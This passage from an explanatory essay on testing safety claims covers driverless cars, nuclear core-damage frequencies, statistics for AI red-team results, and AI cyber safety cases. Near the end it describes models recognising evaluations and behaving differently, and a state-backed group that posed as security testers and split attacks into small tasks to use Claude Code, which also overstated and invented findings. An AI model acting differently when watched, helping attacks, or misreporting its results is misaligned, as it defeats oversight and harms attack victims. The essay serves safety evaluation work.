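This is a serious argument against banning the cars, but it is a weaker excuse for a known fault such as passing school buses. Waymo could address that fault without giving up its service. It developed a software change within weeks and installed it in 12 days. Koopman and Widen's objection is strongest against harms like this, which follow a pattern and which a company could prevent at reasonable cost. They want negligent driving to be "vanishingly small" rather than absent, which is closer to a rate claim than to a universal one.

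Making a separate comparative claim for each group of road users, instead of using a single average, resolves part of the disagreement. Waymo already reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. On this evidence the cars aren't shifting harm from people in cars to people on foot. But the narrower the group, the less can be learned from its count. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Even if they killed a hundred children a year by passing stopped school buses, which is well above the true number, the expected number of such deaths in the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven would be less than 0.01. Zero deaths would therefore be no evidence that the cars are better than human drivers at this. Counting passes, whether or not they hurt anyone, gives an answer much sooner than counting deaths.

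## A very low rate claim: reactor core damage before and after Fukushima

Waymo's cars have had about 183 injury crashes, enough to test a claimed rate by counting. Nuclear engineers make rate claims about core damage, which has happened only a handful of times worldwide. Core damage occurs when a reactor's fuel overheats so badly that its radioactive material could seriously harm the public if it escaped. The core damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Before 2011, regulators accepted calculated frequencies of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years or lower. In March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted.

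### Calculating the frequency

No plant runs for 10,000 years, so engineers calculate the frequency of core damage from more common events, such as pumps failing to start. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on this method, called probabilistic risk assessment. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains and defends it for the agency.

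The analysts list initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a loss of outside electricity, and estimate how often each occurs. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. The probabilities at the branches come from fault trees, which work backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would cause it. Multiplying along a path gives the frequency of that accident, and adding up all the paths that end in core damage gives the total:

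core damage frequency = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often initiating event *i* occurs, and pᵢ is the probability that the plant's protections then fail to save the core.

In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If both fail, batteries keep the cooling running for some hours, and one time in ten nobody restores power before they run out. This path leads to core damage at a rate of 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 per year, or once in 2 million years.

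The result is so low because of the multiplication, which is correct only if the generators fail independently. Suppose that one generator failure in twenty comes from a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel. Both then fail about six times in 10,000 rather than once, and this path to core damage becomes six times as frequent. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, makes the same point with Fukushima's 13 backup generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. The warning is fair, but it somewhat oversimplifies the method. The NRC's first big risk study showed in 1975 that shared causes matter, and analysts have included them since, though they can only include the ones they think of.

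Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, put the calculated frequency of core damage in light-water reactors, the most common type, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. American calculations, most of them from 2008 or later, average about 1 in 20,000. Manufacturers claimed much lower frequencies for new designs, about 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, calculate that a world fleet of 400 reactors would have a major accident every 25 years on average at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and every 2,500 years at 1 in a million.

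### Three accidents or five melted cores

By the time of the Fukushima accident, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (14,572 by Raju's count). A rate of one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years predicts 1.45 events, and a rate of one per 100,000 predicts 0.145. The Poisson test from the driverless car case gives the chance, at each rate, of seeing at least as many events as people have counted.

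| What counts as an event | Events | Chance at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, one each | 3 | 18% | 0.05% |
| The same, with each Fukushima core separate | 5 | 1.6% | below 0.0001% |
| Raju's list of commercial reactors, Fukushima as one | 6 | 0.4% | below 0.0001% |
| Raju's list, with each core separate | 8 | 0.01% | below 0.0001% |

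The record rules out an average of 1 in 100,000 on any of these counts. At a cut-off of 5%, it also rules out 1 in 10,000 if one counts the five melted cores, but not if one counts the three accidents.

Raju's list is longer because it includes three less famous accidents, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The first Saint-Laurent accident melted about 50 kilograms of fuel. It is doubtful that this meets the NRC's definition, which requires enough damage to threaten public health if the radioactive material escaped. A fair test of the calculated rate has to count the same kind of accident that the calculation covers.

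Raju counts the three Fukushima cores separately because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total. That is right for estimating the average number of melted cores per reactor-year, but the Poisson formula assumes independent events, and these three had common causes. The earthquake damaged the power lines to the site, according to NucNet's *IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015), and the tsunami then disabled nearly all the backup generators. Once the first core was melting for lack of power, the others were much more likely to melt too. Treating them as independent therefore exaggerates how improbable the record is.

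Counting Fukushima once has the opposite fault. If some accidents melt several cores, then 1.45 expected core melts correspond to fewer than 1.45 expected accidents, so the chance of three or more accidents is below 18%. Suppose, for illustration, that one accident in three melts three cores and the rest melt one. The claim of 1 in 10,000 then allows for 0.87 expected accidents. The chance of three or more accidents is about 6%, as is the chance of five or more melted cores. The claim narrowly passes a 5% cut-off, but it would fail under a slightly different assumption about how often accidents spread to other cores.

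As with Uber's record, people ran these tests because the accident had just happened, which is the least favourable moment for the claim. After another 5,500 reactor-years without core damage, or about 14 years for 400 reactors, the chance of five or more independent events at the claimed rate would rise from 1.6% to 5.3%.

The calculations gave little help with linked accidents because, as Sornette and colleagues note, they treated each reactor in isolation. In his talk *Beware of the Assumptions*, George Apostolakis (2014), then an NRC commissioner, says the agency's new requirements after Fukushima include considering accidents at several reactors at once.

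### Whether different reactors belong in one count

Siu and colleagues reject worldwide accident counts as a basis for regulation because using them assumes that all reactors are exchangeable, meaning that an accident at one reactor is as much evidence about any other as about that one. But calculated core damage frequencies for American boiling-water reactors alone differ twentyfold, and owners have made large changes to their plants after accidents. Apostolakis compares such counts to the record of US presidents, four of whom were assassinated in 211 years. That record gives a yearly risk of 1.9%, 48 times a firefighter's risk of death at work, and he doesn't think a modern president faces that risk.

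This is a good reason not to use Chernobyl, a Soviet design with few Western relatives, to estimate the frequency at an American plant today. It is a much weaker objection to testing the claim that every reactor has stayed at or below 1 in 10,000, because that test doesn't require the reactors to be alike. If each has its own rate and none exceeds the limit, the expected total is still at most 1.45 accidents. Too many accidents therefore show that at least some reactors exceeded the limit, though not which ones. A defender of the claim can blame the old Soviet plants, but must then exclude their reactor-years as well as their accidents.

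Counting only American light-water reactors leaves one accident, Three Mile Island in 1979, in 3,839 reactor-years. Apostolakis derives a mean estimate of about 1 in 3,800 from this record, with a 90% range from 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 1,300. The average calculated frequency for American plants, 1 in 21,000, falls inside that range. The American record is therefore consistent with the calculations but too short to confirm them.

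Siu and colleagues collect estimates that others made after Fukushima from experience. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000, for American reactors at inland sites, to 1 in 500, for reactors with the same types of containment as those at Fukushima. An estimate that counts three accidents worldwide is about 1 in 5,000, and its 95% confidence interval includes 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 100,000.

Raju draws a much stronger conclusion, that the accident record shows the method to be "seriously flawed". Counting Fukushima as one accident and allowing for safety to improve over time, he calculates a probability of about one in a trillion that the AP1000's claimed frequency is right. This result depends heavily on his assumption that safety has improved steadily, and by no more than fiftyfold, since the early commercial reactors, whereas the AP1000's claimed frequency is more than 700 times lower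 than the average he observes. A new design might really be that much better, but the manufacturer has to show it, and the record of older reactors gives no reason to take such a figure on trust.

How much a single accident changes the estimated risk also depends on the statistical model. A third major accident raises a simple average by about half. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, argue that the usual models wrongly assume independence. They use a moving average, which gives recent years more weight, and find that Fukushima multiplied the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year by ten.

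To get more data, researchers have looked at smaller events. Sornette and colleagues examined 99 nuclear incidents that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. Incidents costing over a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as the risk studies implied. However, the list mixes different kinds of nuclear facility, and the comparison relies on a risk curve from the 1970s. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) instead estimate the core damage frequency from precursors, which are events that went part of the way towards an accident. They consider the calculations useful but recommend checking the overall figure against experience.

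Siu and colleagues use risk assessments to put the chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States at about 0.5% a year. Risk assessments used this way can be tested against what happens, although defenders of the calculations sometimes say that the assessments only describe what engineers currently know and don't predict the future.

### The tsunami and the calculation

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had assumed that a tsunami at the site would reach about 6 metres, but the one that came was about 14 metres high. This underestimate matters for the calculated frequency of core damage, however the events are counted.

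An analyst who accepts the 6-metre figure will leave higher waves out of the list of initiating events or give them a tiny frequency. Suppose a wave able to flood both generators and the batteries reaches the invented plant once in 5,000 years. Such waves alone add 1 in 5,000 per year to the core damage frequency, nearly 70 times as much as the loss of outside power adds, even with shared generator failures included. The total would be wrong however carefully the analyst had measured the reliability of the generators.

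The tsunami is therefore an undercutting defeater for the calculated figure at Fukushima and at any other coastal plant where engineers chose the assumed tsunami height in the same way, even if nothing has happened there. It has much less bearing on a plant far inland. If the generators had stood on a hill and all three cores had survived, the world count would have stayed at two major accidents, which is unremarkable at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but the assumed height would have been just as wrong.

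Whether the wave refutes the planners' assumption depends on what they assumed. If they meant that no wave higher than the one they planned for would ever come, a single higher wave proves them wrong. If they meant that one would come once in 10,000 years, the chance of seeing it at a given plant within 40 years is only 0.4%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred coastal plants facing separate hazards would see such a wave in that time is about 33%. The wave could therefore have been bad luck, and deciding whether the assumption was reasonable requires geological evidence of whether large waves are more frequent on that coast than the planners supposed.

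Siu and colleagues caution that an accident by an unlikely route doesn't prove an assessment wrong, since the analysts considered every route they included possible. That is fair if the event tree included the route with a defensible frequency, but less reassuring if the route was missing. Siu and colleagues also acknowledge that published uncertainty ranges usually cover errors in the failure rates but leave out accidents nobody thought of, and they describe the treatment of tsunamis as less mature than that of faults inside the plant. The gap in Japan went beyond the calculations. According to NucNet's *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was Simply Unthinkable Says IAEA Fukushima Report*, the International Atomic Energy Agency found a widespread assumption that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable", which regulators did not challenge.

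Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the calculation of core damage frequency cannot account for dependence between an initiating event and the protections against it, so its result tends to be too low. "Cannot" seems too strong, because analysts can assign the generators a higher probability of failure in an event tree that starts with a flood than in one that starts with a power cut. But they will do so only if they expect the flood to reach the generators, and the mistake at Fukushima was not expecting that.

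The NRC's response to Fukushima mainly addressed design assumptions. It required American plants to prepare for natural events worse than those they were designed for. Siu and colleagues say that worldwide accident statistics played no significant role in the response, but they accept that a large gap between calculation and experience can prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

A rate claim therefore needs two tests. One compares the number of events with the number the claim allows, using a definition of an event fixed beforehand. The other checks whether the calculation included each kind of event that occurred, harmful or not, and gave it a defensible frequency. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 damaged no core, so it is not in the table's counts. The NRC's risk study of that year gave the fire only a cursory analysis. As the lessons of the fire became clear, engineers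 developed detailed fire models and used them in later assessments.

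## A tested harm rate: one harmful output against a clean set of results

Nuclear engineers have to calculate the rate of core damage because they can't wait for enough accidents to count. AI developers can instead send a model hundreds of dangerous requests and count the harmful answers, which they call red-teaming. Developers will want to cite a test with no harmful answers in a safety case, and critics will want to cite even one harmful answer against it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence each result provides. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, and readers can check it with a calculator.

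### Zero harms and one harm

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Either it has an elevated harm rate *p*, the proportion of test prompts it answers harmfully, or its rate is half that. According to Kaur, a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often.

If the *n* tests are independent, the chance of no harm at rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of exactly one is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing each by the same expression for *p*/2 gives the likelihood ratios:

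no harm: Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

one harm: Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

The 2 appears because any particular test is twice as likely to produce a harm at the elevated rate. The rest of Λ₁ comes from the *n* − 1 tests that produced no harm, and it favours the lower rate.

Kaur's main example has 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000. The chance of a clean result is 59.4% at the elevated rate and 77.1% at half that rate, so the ratio Λ₀ is 0.77. The chance of exactly one harmful output is 30.9% at the elevated rate and 20.1% at half that rate, so Λ₁ is 1.54. Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. A clean result is 0.375 bits of evidence for safety, and one harmful output is 0.625 bits against it.

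Neither result is strong evidence about which rate is correct. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would put the chance of the elevated rate at 44% after a clean test and at 61% after one harmful output.

### When a single harm favours the lower rate

For small rates, the formulas reduce to a simple rule. If the elevated rate predicts *m* = *np* harms and the testers find *k*, the evidence for the elevated rate is about

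k − 0.72m bits.

Each observed harm adds one bit to the total, and each harm that the elevated rate predicts subtracts 0.72 bits. A positive total favours the elevated rate, and a negative total favours the lower one. If the elevated rate predicts *m* harms, a clean result and a single harm carry equal weight in opposite directions when 0.72*m* is one half. With 520 tests, this happens at an elevated rate of about 1.33 in 1,000, which Kaur calls the crossing rate.

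| Elevated rate | Harms it predicts in 520 tests | Evidence from a clean result | Evidence from exactly one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the elevated rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.375 bits for the lower rate | 0.625 bits for the elevated rate |
| 1.33 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.5 bits for the lower rate | 0.5 bits for the elevated rate |
| 2.67 in 1,000 | 1.39 | 1 bit for the lower rate | none |
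| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |

In the last row, a single harm is evidence that the model is safer. The expected number of harms is 5.2 at a rate of 1 in 100 and 2.6 at a rate of 1 in 200, so exactly one harm is nearly seven times as probable at the lower rate. Two or three harms would also favour the lower rate, while four or more would favour the higher one.

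Kaur mentions this change of direction, but the paper's table gives only magnitudes. The abstract describes a clean result as "outweighing" a single failure whenever the elevated rate is above the crossing rate. That description fits elevated rates between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000, where the two results favour different rates and the clean one is stronger evidence. At 1 in 100, Kaur's example, both results favour the lower rate, so the clean result has no opposing evidence to outweigh.

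The harmful output that supports a rate of 1 in 200 over a rate of 1 in 100 also refutes the claim that the model never answers such requests harmfully. Even a rate of 1 in 200 may be far too high for the use in question.

Another limitation of a likelihood ratio is that it compares only the hypotheses someone has proposed. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100,000, one harm in 520 tests gives almost exactly one bit of evidence, which only doubles the odds. But at that rate the chance of any harm in 520 tests is about 0.5%, so a sensible tester would suspect that both proposed rates are too low. Exactly one harm is about 60 times as probable at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 100,000. The one-bit figure is small because the two proposed rates are close together, so it is a poor guide to how worried the tester should be.

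### How many tests a clean result needs

A developer needs about 4.6/*p* tests, where *p* is the elevated rate, for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. That is 458 tests if *p* is 1 in 100, 4,602 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 if it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

How large a shift is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should ask for a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 tests at a harm rate of 1 in 100 but 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. A smaller set of clean tests still gives an upper bound on the harm rate by the rule of three. For 520 tests, the bound is about 1 in 174.

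Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most a developer could feasibly run and concludes that, for rarer harms, developers should seek other evidence instead of larger test sets. But that limit is an assumption about budgets, and it already looks low. OpenAI has tested four models by replaying about 1.3 million real conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

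Counting harmful answers also discards information, because a prompt that the model refuses in one test may still get a harmful answer one time in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated that probability for each test prompt and extrapolated from the ten riskiest to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This method avoids Kaur's limit but requires another assumption, that the risk keeps growing in the same pattern beyond the prompts tested.

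### From "how often" to "cannot"

The comparison changes if the developer claims that the model cannot produce a certain output, such as working instructions for making a particular poison, by any method in class E. Suppose a tester reports a method that gets the instructions, and colleagues repeat it with the same result. If the model is incapable, everyone involved has made a mistake, such as overlooking that the instructions wouldn't work or that the tester's software fetched them from a website. Let ε be the chance that such a mistake survives the check. If the model is capable and the method is sound, the check will almost certainly succeed, so the likelihood ratio is about 1/ε.

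With ε at 1%, the reproduced output makes the odds of capability 100 times higher, which is about 6.6 bits of evidence. As ε approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, and the evidence approaches the strength of a logical refutation of a universal claim. Earlier failed prompts don't weaken this evidence, however many there were, because an incapable model would fail on every prompt, while a capable one need only succeed on some.

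A clean result from a fixed list of prompts has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because it is nearly as probable if the model can give the instructions as if it can't. A capable model may give them only in response to an unusual prompt that isn't on the list. Adding similar prompts helps little, because a capable model doesn't have to give the instructions at any minimum rate when asked in ordinary ways.

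Kaur warns against dividing 1/ε by the weight of a clean result in the rate test, because 1/ε concerns what the model can do and the weight concerns how often it does it. With ε at 1%, the division would make the reproduced output look about 18 times as strong as the clean result.

Kaur's two figures for capability also need caution, because they can't both describe the same search. Treating a clean result as worthless requires a search that would probably miss a real ability, but valuing a success at 1/ε requires one that would almost certainly find it. The 1/ε figure applies to the later check, when somebody tries to reproduce an output already found. If a whole search finds a real ability only 5% of the time and has the same chance ε of a false alarm, a success is worth 0.05/ε. The difference in value between a success and a clean result is then smaller than Kaur suggests, but still large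 when ε is small.

In one of Kaur's invented examples of a better search, a team of skilled attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The team's failure would give 3.17 bits of evidence for safety, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts at an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would give no evidence of safety. Developers therefore need to measure how often the search succeeds on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Kaur says almost no laboratory reports this success rate.

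In *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) point out that courts hear how rarely two people share a DNA profile but seldom how often laboratories report a match by mistake. Suppose the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 1,000 comparisons. The reported match then has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, not a billion. If there was little other evidence and the odds before the match were 1,000 to 1 against the suspect being the source, the match brings them only to even.

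Repeating a test lowers ε only if the second test can avoid the first one's error. One laboratory misread a mixture of a victim's and an attacker's DNA as Timothy Durham's profile, and a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, then wrongly convicted him of rape. Thompson and colleagues note that a retest can repeat such a misreading. Similarly, an automated judge that mistakes plausible nonsense for working instructions will probably do so every time the tester reruns the prompt, so someone needs to check the output by a different method.

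### Correlated tests

The rate calculations treat the tests as independent, but test writers often produce many prompts by varying a few templates. A model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be about as informative:

effective n = n / [1 + (c − 1)ρ]

Here *c* is the average number of tests in a cluster, such as the variations on one template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. Every test counts in full if ρ is 0, while each cluster counts as a single test if ρ is 1. With 25 prompts to a template and ρ at only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent tests. A clean result at an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 would then carry about 0.11 bits instead of 0.375. The formula is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the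 clusters directly where they matter.

Correcting for clusters can make a large difference. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, calculated that its 2,400 answers to 120 prompts were about as informative as 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correction tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

Developers don't always publish enough information to make the correction. In 2023, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Kaur points out that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of them were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the rate per response, which readers can't calculate from the report.

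The problem is worse when red-teamers adapt as they go. Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial if the same person chose each prompt based on the last answer. An independent second trial would have to start over with a different person or a different random starting point.

### Prompts unlike real use

Independent tests, however many, measure the harm rate only on the kind of prompts tested. Suppose a model is harmless in English but often harmful in another language, which accounts for half of real use but is missing from the test. Even a very large test could come back clean while users often saw harmful outputs. To draw a conclusion about real use, a developer has to argue that the test prompts resemble the ones users send.

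Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Some difference is to be expected, because most real messages are innocent and the test sets are meant to resemble attacks. Kaur accepts that the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, of which no large public collection seems to exist.

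Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers had new models answer messages from earlier conversations, predicted how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur, and checked the predictions after release. They concentrated on misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of 11 comparisons, their predictions were more accurate than the assumption that nothing had changed since the previous model. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method also loses precision when the misbehaviour is rare enough.

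### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, though the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements of such awareness in models' written reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

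Running more tests doesn't solve this, and a longer clean record can even become evidence for the elevated rate. Suppose the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and a model with that rate has a 1% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout, while a model with the lower rate never does this. After 520 clean tests, the evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of about 5, instead of the 14 that independent tests would give. After 1,000 clean tests, it favours the elevated rate by a factor of 1.5, because a clean record that long would be unlikely even from the safer model, which should have produced about five harmful outputs by then.

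*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) proves a more general version of this result, using the conservative Bayesian method that Strigini and others have applied to driverless cars. In one example, an assessor is 75% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to be confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, every clean test raises that confidence. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, clean tests raise confidence at first and then lower it, because the tests may be too easy or the checker may be missing failures. In some cases, a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none would. These results depend on the method's worst-case assumptions, but a broken test can produce a clean record, as happened with the pharmacy chatbot's checking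 program, which could read doses only in digits.

### Which limits apply to events in use

Field events come from real use, so nobody needs to argue that the prompts resemble real use until the users or the product change. A harmful answer to a real customer counts however the model interpreted the situation. Real use can therefore reveal failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught.

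Correlation affects field events as much as tests. If a thousand users copy the same prompt from a forum and each gets a harmful answer, those answers are much closer to one discovery than to a thousand independent failures. Judging a rate claim against them requires an estimate of how often people will use that prompt. A claim of "never" or "cannot" is defeated by one genuine harmful answer within its scope, whether or not the answers are correlated.

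Errors in checking also matter in both settings. When harms are rare, false alarms can outnumber real harms, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for automated labelling of online content. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful and the labelling program wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the measured rate will be about a hundred times too high. The opposite error, missing real harms, makes a clean record unreliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents serving real customers. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations known to contain them, and no statistical correction can recover the true rate from a report of zero.

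Events in use are also harder to weigh against a claimed rate than the results of planned tests. A tester knows that there were 520 prompts, but a screenshot of a harmful answer on social media doesn't show how many harmless answers the model gave. To calculate how strongly the screenshot counts against the rate, someone has to find out how many answers the model had given in total and how many harmful ones nobody reported.

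## A capability-absence claim: cyberattacks with the help of an AI model

Kaur's calculation for "cannot" assumes that the developer has already said what the model cannot do, and by which methods. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might do this for cyberattacks. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote the template in November 2024 for a hypothetical model and did not vouch for any real one. No developer could honestly complete it for a leading model today, because the template requires the model to fail tests that leading models now pass.

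Goemans and colleagues call this an inability argument: the system "is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A model that refuses to carry out an attack still counts as capable if it could do so. A developer who relies on refusals and filters has to make what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, that the system cannot do X with its existing safeguards in place.

### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test score

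The template's top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet derive a reliable probability of harm from test results. Leaving the number out is honest, but it makes the top claim hard to refute. If the model helps one criminal gang, people can disagree about whether that is acceptable, and the developer has set no limit that would settle the disagreement.

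The developer then divides attacks into conventional ones, which use techniques already seen, and novel ones, which would use AI for methods nobody yet knows. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each with an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, tries to find and exploit software weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a water supply. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to or above the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

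Attackers are grouped into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as helping an attacker perform like one in a higher tier. They want developers to test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the AI model doesn't help with those, they reason, it is unlikely to be very dangerous in the others.

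Testers can't have amateurs attack a real water supply, so they use proxy tasks. In the example these are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden string of text. One set measures skill at finding weaknesses and the other measures skill at exploiting them. Ideally the developer sets the pass marks by measuring how well people in each tier do with only an internet search. The testers run the model on the challenges, and the developer argues that the model scored badly because it lacks the ability, and that better prompting or software would not have changed the result.

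| Step | What the developer claims | A defeater that the authors list |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list of attackers, attacks and targets covers the easiest ways to do harm | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the challenges is no help in a real attack | Evaluators have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly |
| Pass marks | A score below the mark means no practical benefit to the attacker | Combined scores may not reflect the full range of real ability |
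| Elicitation | The testers got as much out of the model as the attacker could | Attackers may keep better methods or training data to themselves |
| Novel attacks | The developer will notice new kinds of attack and respond | Harm may come faster than the response |

In the notation for capability-absence claims, T is raising a technical non-expert to a higher tier, and E is the set of methods open to that attacker, so E depends on who the attacker is. Goemans and colleagues consider elicitation inadequate when it falls short of what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably achieve. Testers must therefore try much harder to elicit the capability if the attacker is a state than if it is a data analyst.

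A high test score doesn't show that the model can help the attacker, even though a low score is supposed to show that it can't. A model might solve exercises and still be useless to an amateur facing a real power station. So a high score rebuts the lowest claim, that the model scores below the pass mark, but only undercuts the claims above it.

### A ransomware seller with few skills

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a UK-based seller of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January and charged $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic concluded that the seller depended almost completely on Claude and could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without it.

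If a developer had made the template's claim about the model involved, the claim would stand, because the worked example concerns attacks on infrastructure and the seller is not known to have attacked any. However, Goemans and colleagues also mention malware development as a kind of attack to consider. If Anthropic is right, the case would disprove a claim that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher tier at writing malware.

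If the developer had tested only the two sets of challenges in the example, the case would undercut the choice of tasks, since a model could do badly at both and still help someone write ransomware. If the developer had tested malware writing and found no ability, the case would undercut the elicitation, because the seller's product became more sophisticated through continued prompting. Whether the case would rebut the top claim depends on how much harm from ransomware counts as acceptable.

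Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill largely from how the seller used Claude, which is indirect evidence. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows internals well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code, so heavy reliance doesn't prove that someone couldn't have written the code alone. Anthropic analysed the ransomware and called it capable, but named no victims and didn't say which version of Claude the seller used.

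Even the seller's starting tier is uncertain. Goemans and colleagues put "opportunistic cyber criminals" in the apprentice tier, along with people who have a few years of professional experience. The seller's occupation fits that tier, but Anthropic's account of their skill suggests a lower one. Any claim about uplift needs a measured starting point, which is also hard to establish in experiments on AI and laboratory biology.

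The ransomware case attracted little direct criticism. *Threat report*, on the German technology site heise, expresses surprise at how bluntly AI companies describe the effects of their own products. Expert Insights' *Anthropic* adds that these are only the known attacks, and that more sophisticated gangs would probably hide better or use models with weaker safeguards.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

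Security experts were much harsher about Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to GTG-1002, its name for a well-resourced group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its operators wrote software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, and told Claude they worked for security companies doing defensive tests.

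Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check all its results.

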